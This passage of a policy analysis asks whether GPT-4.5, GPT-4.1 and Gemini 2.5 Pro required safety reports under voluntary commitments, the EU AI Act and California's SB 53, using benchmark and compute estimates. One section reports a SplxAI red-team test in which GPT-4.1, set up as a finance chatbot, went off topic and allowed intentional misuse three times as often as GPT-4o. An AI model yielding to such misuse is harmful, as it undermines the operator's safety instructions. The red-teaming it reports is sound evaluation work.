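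| Safety report | same day | no system card | after 22 days |
| Ability score | 137.2 | 137.4 | 144.0 |
| Best score already on the market | 142.3 (o1) | 144.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 142.3 (o1) |
| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | probably over 10^25 | probably over 10^25 |
| July 2023 clause, fixed baseline | in | in | in |
| July 2023 clause, moving baseline | out | out | in |
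| Hiroshima code | probably in | arguable | in |
| Seoul footnote | probably out | probably out | in |
| EU AI Act (hypothetical) | in, but OpenAI could contest it | probably in | probably in |
| California's SB 53 (hypothetical) | probably in | probably out | unclear |

The ability scores come from *AI capabilities progress has sped up* by Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI calculated the scores after the models were released, and each has a margin of error of several points. But the ranking matches what people found at the time. On GPT-4.5's launch day, Kahn reported that early users thought it was worse than o1, o3-mini and the Chinese model R1 at mathematics, coding and logic. It also seemed to trail Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three days earlier.

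If the July 2023 clause sets a fixed baseline, all three models exceed it by more than 11 points, since GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the index. On that reading, OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1, provided the release was "significant". But GPT-4.1 nano, which was cheaper to use than any earlier OpenAI model, also exceeds the baseline, with a score of 130.5. By 2025 a fixed baseline covered some of the weakest products a leading company sold, which makes OpenAI's preference for a moving one easier to understand.

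With a moving baseline, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4.1 is in scope, because GPT-4.5 is about five points below o1 and GPT-4.1 is nearly seven below Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 and o4-mini were bad examples for OpenAI to choose, because it released them two days after GPT-4.1 and the clause's example refers to "currently released" models. GPT-4.1 is still out of scope, since o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already on the market and both were stronger.

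This depends on measuring power by benchmarks, which the clause doesn't require. *GPT-4.5*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, expected the model to take first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. If OpenAI had measured power by such votes, GPT-4.5 might have been in scope. The post also maintains that GPT-4.5 is a frontier model whatever the benchmarks show, mainly because it was the largest model the public had been able to try. None of the voluntary texts defines frontier models by size in this way.

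Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by less than two points, which is within the margin of error. Google could hardly have used this narrow lead to argue that the commitments didn't cover the model, because it was advertising that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report in apparent*, thought the model was almost certainly covered.

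A company could avoid owing any report by combining the moving baseline with the argument about early launches. Google never tried this, but the dates would have allowed it. OpenAI released o3, which scores 146.8, on 16 April, the day Google published its first model card. Google didn't release the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 146.2, until 17 June, and by then OpenAI had also released o3-pro, which scores 148.8. If the duty to report started only with the final version, it would have started after Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost its lead. The model would have been experimental for all three weeks in which it was clearly in scope.

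The White House's September 2023 clause wouldn't have changed the result for GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used the signatory's own most advanced model as the baseline, and OpenAI's o1 was already better than both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1.

**The Hiroshima code.** Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most advanced AI systems in the world by any measure. GPT-4.5 is a little harder to classify. At least four models on the market scored higher, but it was OpenAI's largest model and one of the year's most anticipated releases. By mid-April, seven models on Epoch AI's list ranked above GPT-4.1. OpenAI could argue that the eighth-ranked model isn't among the "most advanced", or that a model built for developers isn't a "significant" release. The second argument became less convincing in May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT.

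The Seoul footnote in the UK government text probably doesn't cover GPT-4.5 or GPT-4.1, because they don't match the most advanced models overall. The looser reading, which counts each leading company's best model, excludes them too, because OpenAI's best model was o1.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 could both qualify if a model only has to match the leaders at one thing. On OpenAI's test of factual questions about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly and o1 answered 55%. GPT-4.1 could read about as much text at once as Google's models, which had led on this for a year. But the footnote would then also cover dozens of other models, so most people would probably exclude these two.

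TIME's article also criticises xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, for launching Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Grok 4 scores 147.4, about one point less than o3-pro, which had come out a month earlier. Read strictly, the footnote therefore doesn't cover Grok 4. Few people would accept that result for a company's new flagship, and a one-point gap is well within the margin of error.

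A rule that allows a model to be up to a year behind would have covered all three disputed models. No model that was at least a year old when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 scores above 127.3, which is ten points below GPT-4.1's score. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, now uses a rule of this kind for membership, and GPT-4.1 was a frontier model under that rule.

The EU AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, after all three were released. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the Act's threshold of 10^25. It also thinks that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the threshold, but it labels both judgements speculative and gives no figures. It bases its GPT-4.1 judgement on the model's performance and on how much hardware OpenAI had.

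CyberScoop's article treats GPT-4.1 as a fine-tuned model. If OpenAI did make it by training GPT-4o further, the result under the Act would be the same, because the Commission counts a company's updated model as the same model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is already above the threshold.

OpenAI could have contested the presumption for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is the real case closest to Birch, the invented model that was expensive to train and disappointing to use. OpenAI would have had to make roughly the claim it deleted from the system card, with the benchmark results as evidence.

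The Act would have required OpenAI to evaluate GPT-4.1 and document it for the authorities, but not to publish a system card. So even in the EU, the public might have learned no more about the model than it did.

**California's SB 53.** The governor signed SB 53 five months after the last of these releases. Its threshold of 10^26 operations falls in the middle of the estimates for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI seems to have inferred its figure from benchmark scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Applied to GPT-4.5, that gives a range from:

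6.4 × 10^25 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP

to:

6.4 × 10^25 × 2.2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Other evidence suggests a higher number. Interconnects cites estimates that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. By comparison, Anderljung and colleagues expected 10^26 operations to cost $100 million or more.

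The benchmark method also probably underestimates GPT-4.5's compute, because it infers compute from scores and GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI originally meant it to be GPT-5. It is therefore more likely than not that GPT-4.5 passed the Californian threshold, though nobody outside OpenAI can be sure.

GPT-4.1 was much cheaper to run than GPT-4.5, which suggests a smaller model that took less compute to train. There is very little evidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute. Epoch AI can't infer it from benchmarks, because reasoning models get some of their ability from the computing they do while answering. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which puts them below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data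 above 10^26 FLOP. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was typical, it was below California's threshold.

SB 53 might then have covered only the model that OpenAI said wasn't a frontier model, and not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the market. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the threshold, though, Google would have had to publish its report by 25 March. The law exempts access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google could have argued in California too that the release was "experimental". But it would have struggled to show that a launch to all its free users was mainly for development or evaluation.

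### The dispute over GPT-4.1

The argument that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report is partly sensible. OpenAI had already tested stronger models, including o1, for severe dangers and judged them safe enough to release. A weaker model from the same company probably can't help a terrorist or a hacker more than the stronger models can. OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini that same week, so it put its effort into the models most likely to be dangerous.

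A safety report covers more than severe dangers, and a weaker model can be easier to misuse. SplxAI, which sells red-teaming, set up GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as financial advice chatbots with the same safety instructions and ran more than 1,000 simulated tests. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The test used only one scenario, and SplxAI had written the instructions for GPT-4o, whereas OpenAI advises customers to give GPT-4.1 more explicit ones. But SplxAI found that adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions didn't solve the problem, and its staff needed four to five hours to write new ones that worked better. Businesses switching from GPT-4o would have wanted to know this, and under the July 2023 text, a report should include adversarial test results.

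Dominik Jurinčić, who worked on the tests, objected that OpenAI had presented GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model for businesses. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports a gain of 21.4 points over GPT-4o on a benchmark of software tasks. Customers were comparing GPT-4.1 with the model they already used, but the July clause compares it with the best model on the market. In February 2025, OpenAI also listed GPT-4o's system card as an example of its reports on "new frontier AI systems". GPT-4o had been slightly ahead of the market in May 2024. Eleven months later, GPT-4.1 scored about nine points higher but didn't count, because other models had improved even more.

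Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower criticism. Adler accepted that people can disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and thought dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it, but said OpenAI should be clearer about "having backed off". The dates give this some support. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI calls them the first launch under the new version of its Preparedness Framework. GPT-4.1 had come out two days earlier, so OpenAI was apparently not yet using the framework it cited to CyberScoop when it released that model.

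In May 2025 OpenAI opened a safety evaluations hub, a web page where it posts its models' scores, including GPT-4.1's, on tests for harmful content, jailbreaks and invented facts. This is better than publishing nothing, since anyone can compare models there, but GPT-4.1's scores came a month after its launch and leave out much of what a system card contains, such as tests for dangerous abilities.

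GPT-4.5 is the hardest case for OpenAI to explain, because OpenAI published a full system card for it but none for GPT-4.1, the model that replaced it. OpenAI described both as not frontier models, and they have almost the same ability score, so its definition of "frontier" can't account for the difference.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Gemini's first model card "meager." He suggested that Google might have launched its best model before finishing its tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the full launch. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release, and Doshi's account fits the second explanation. Outsiders couldn't check either claim in April, which was much of Bankston's point.

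Google also said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model. The July 2023 promise applied to each significant new model in scope, so one report per family would not fulfill it if a family contained more than one such model.

In its briefing, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first report came so late and mentioned no outside testers. It also accuses Google of "explicitly" violating another Seoul promise, to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google had declined to tell reporters whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro.

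The charge about the spirit of the text seems fair. "Explicitly" is too strong for the other charge, since the promise has no deadline and could refer to a company's general process rather than to each model. But refusing to answer a direct question is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*, reports that the letter asked Google to name the testers for each release and give the dates of their tests.

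In August, Google told TIME that the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the 25 March release. Its official statement had described checks by the institute as "part of our development process", which most readers would take to mean before the launch. Under the Seoul text, companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google hadn't promised to give the institute the model before the release.
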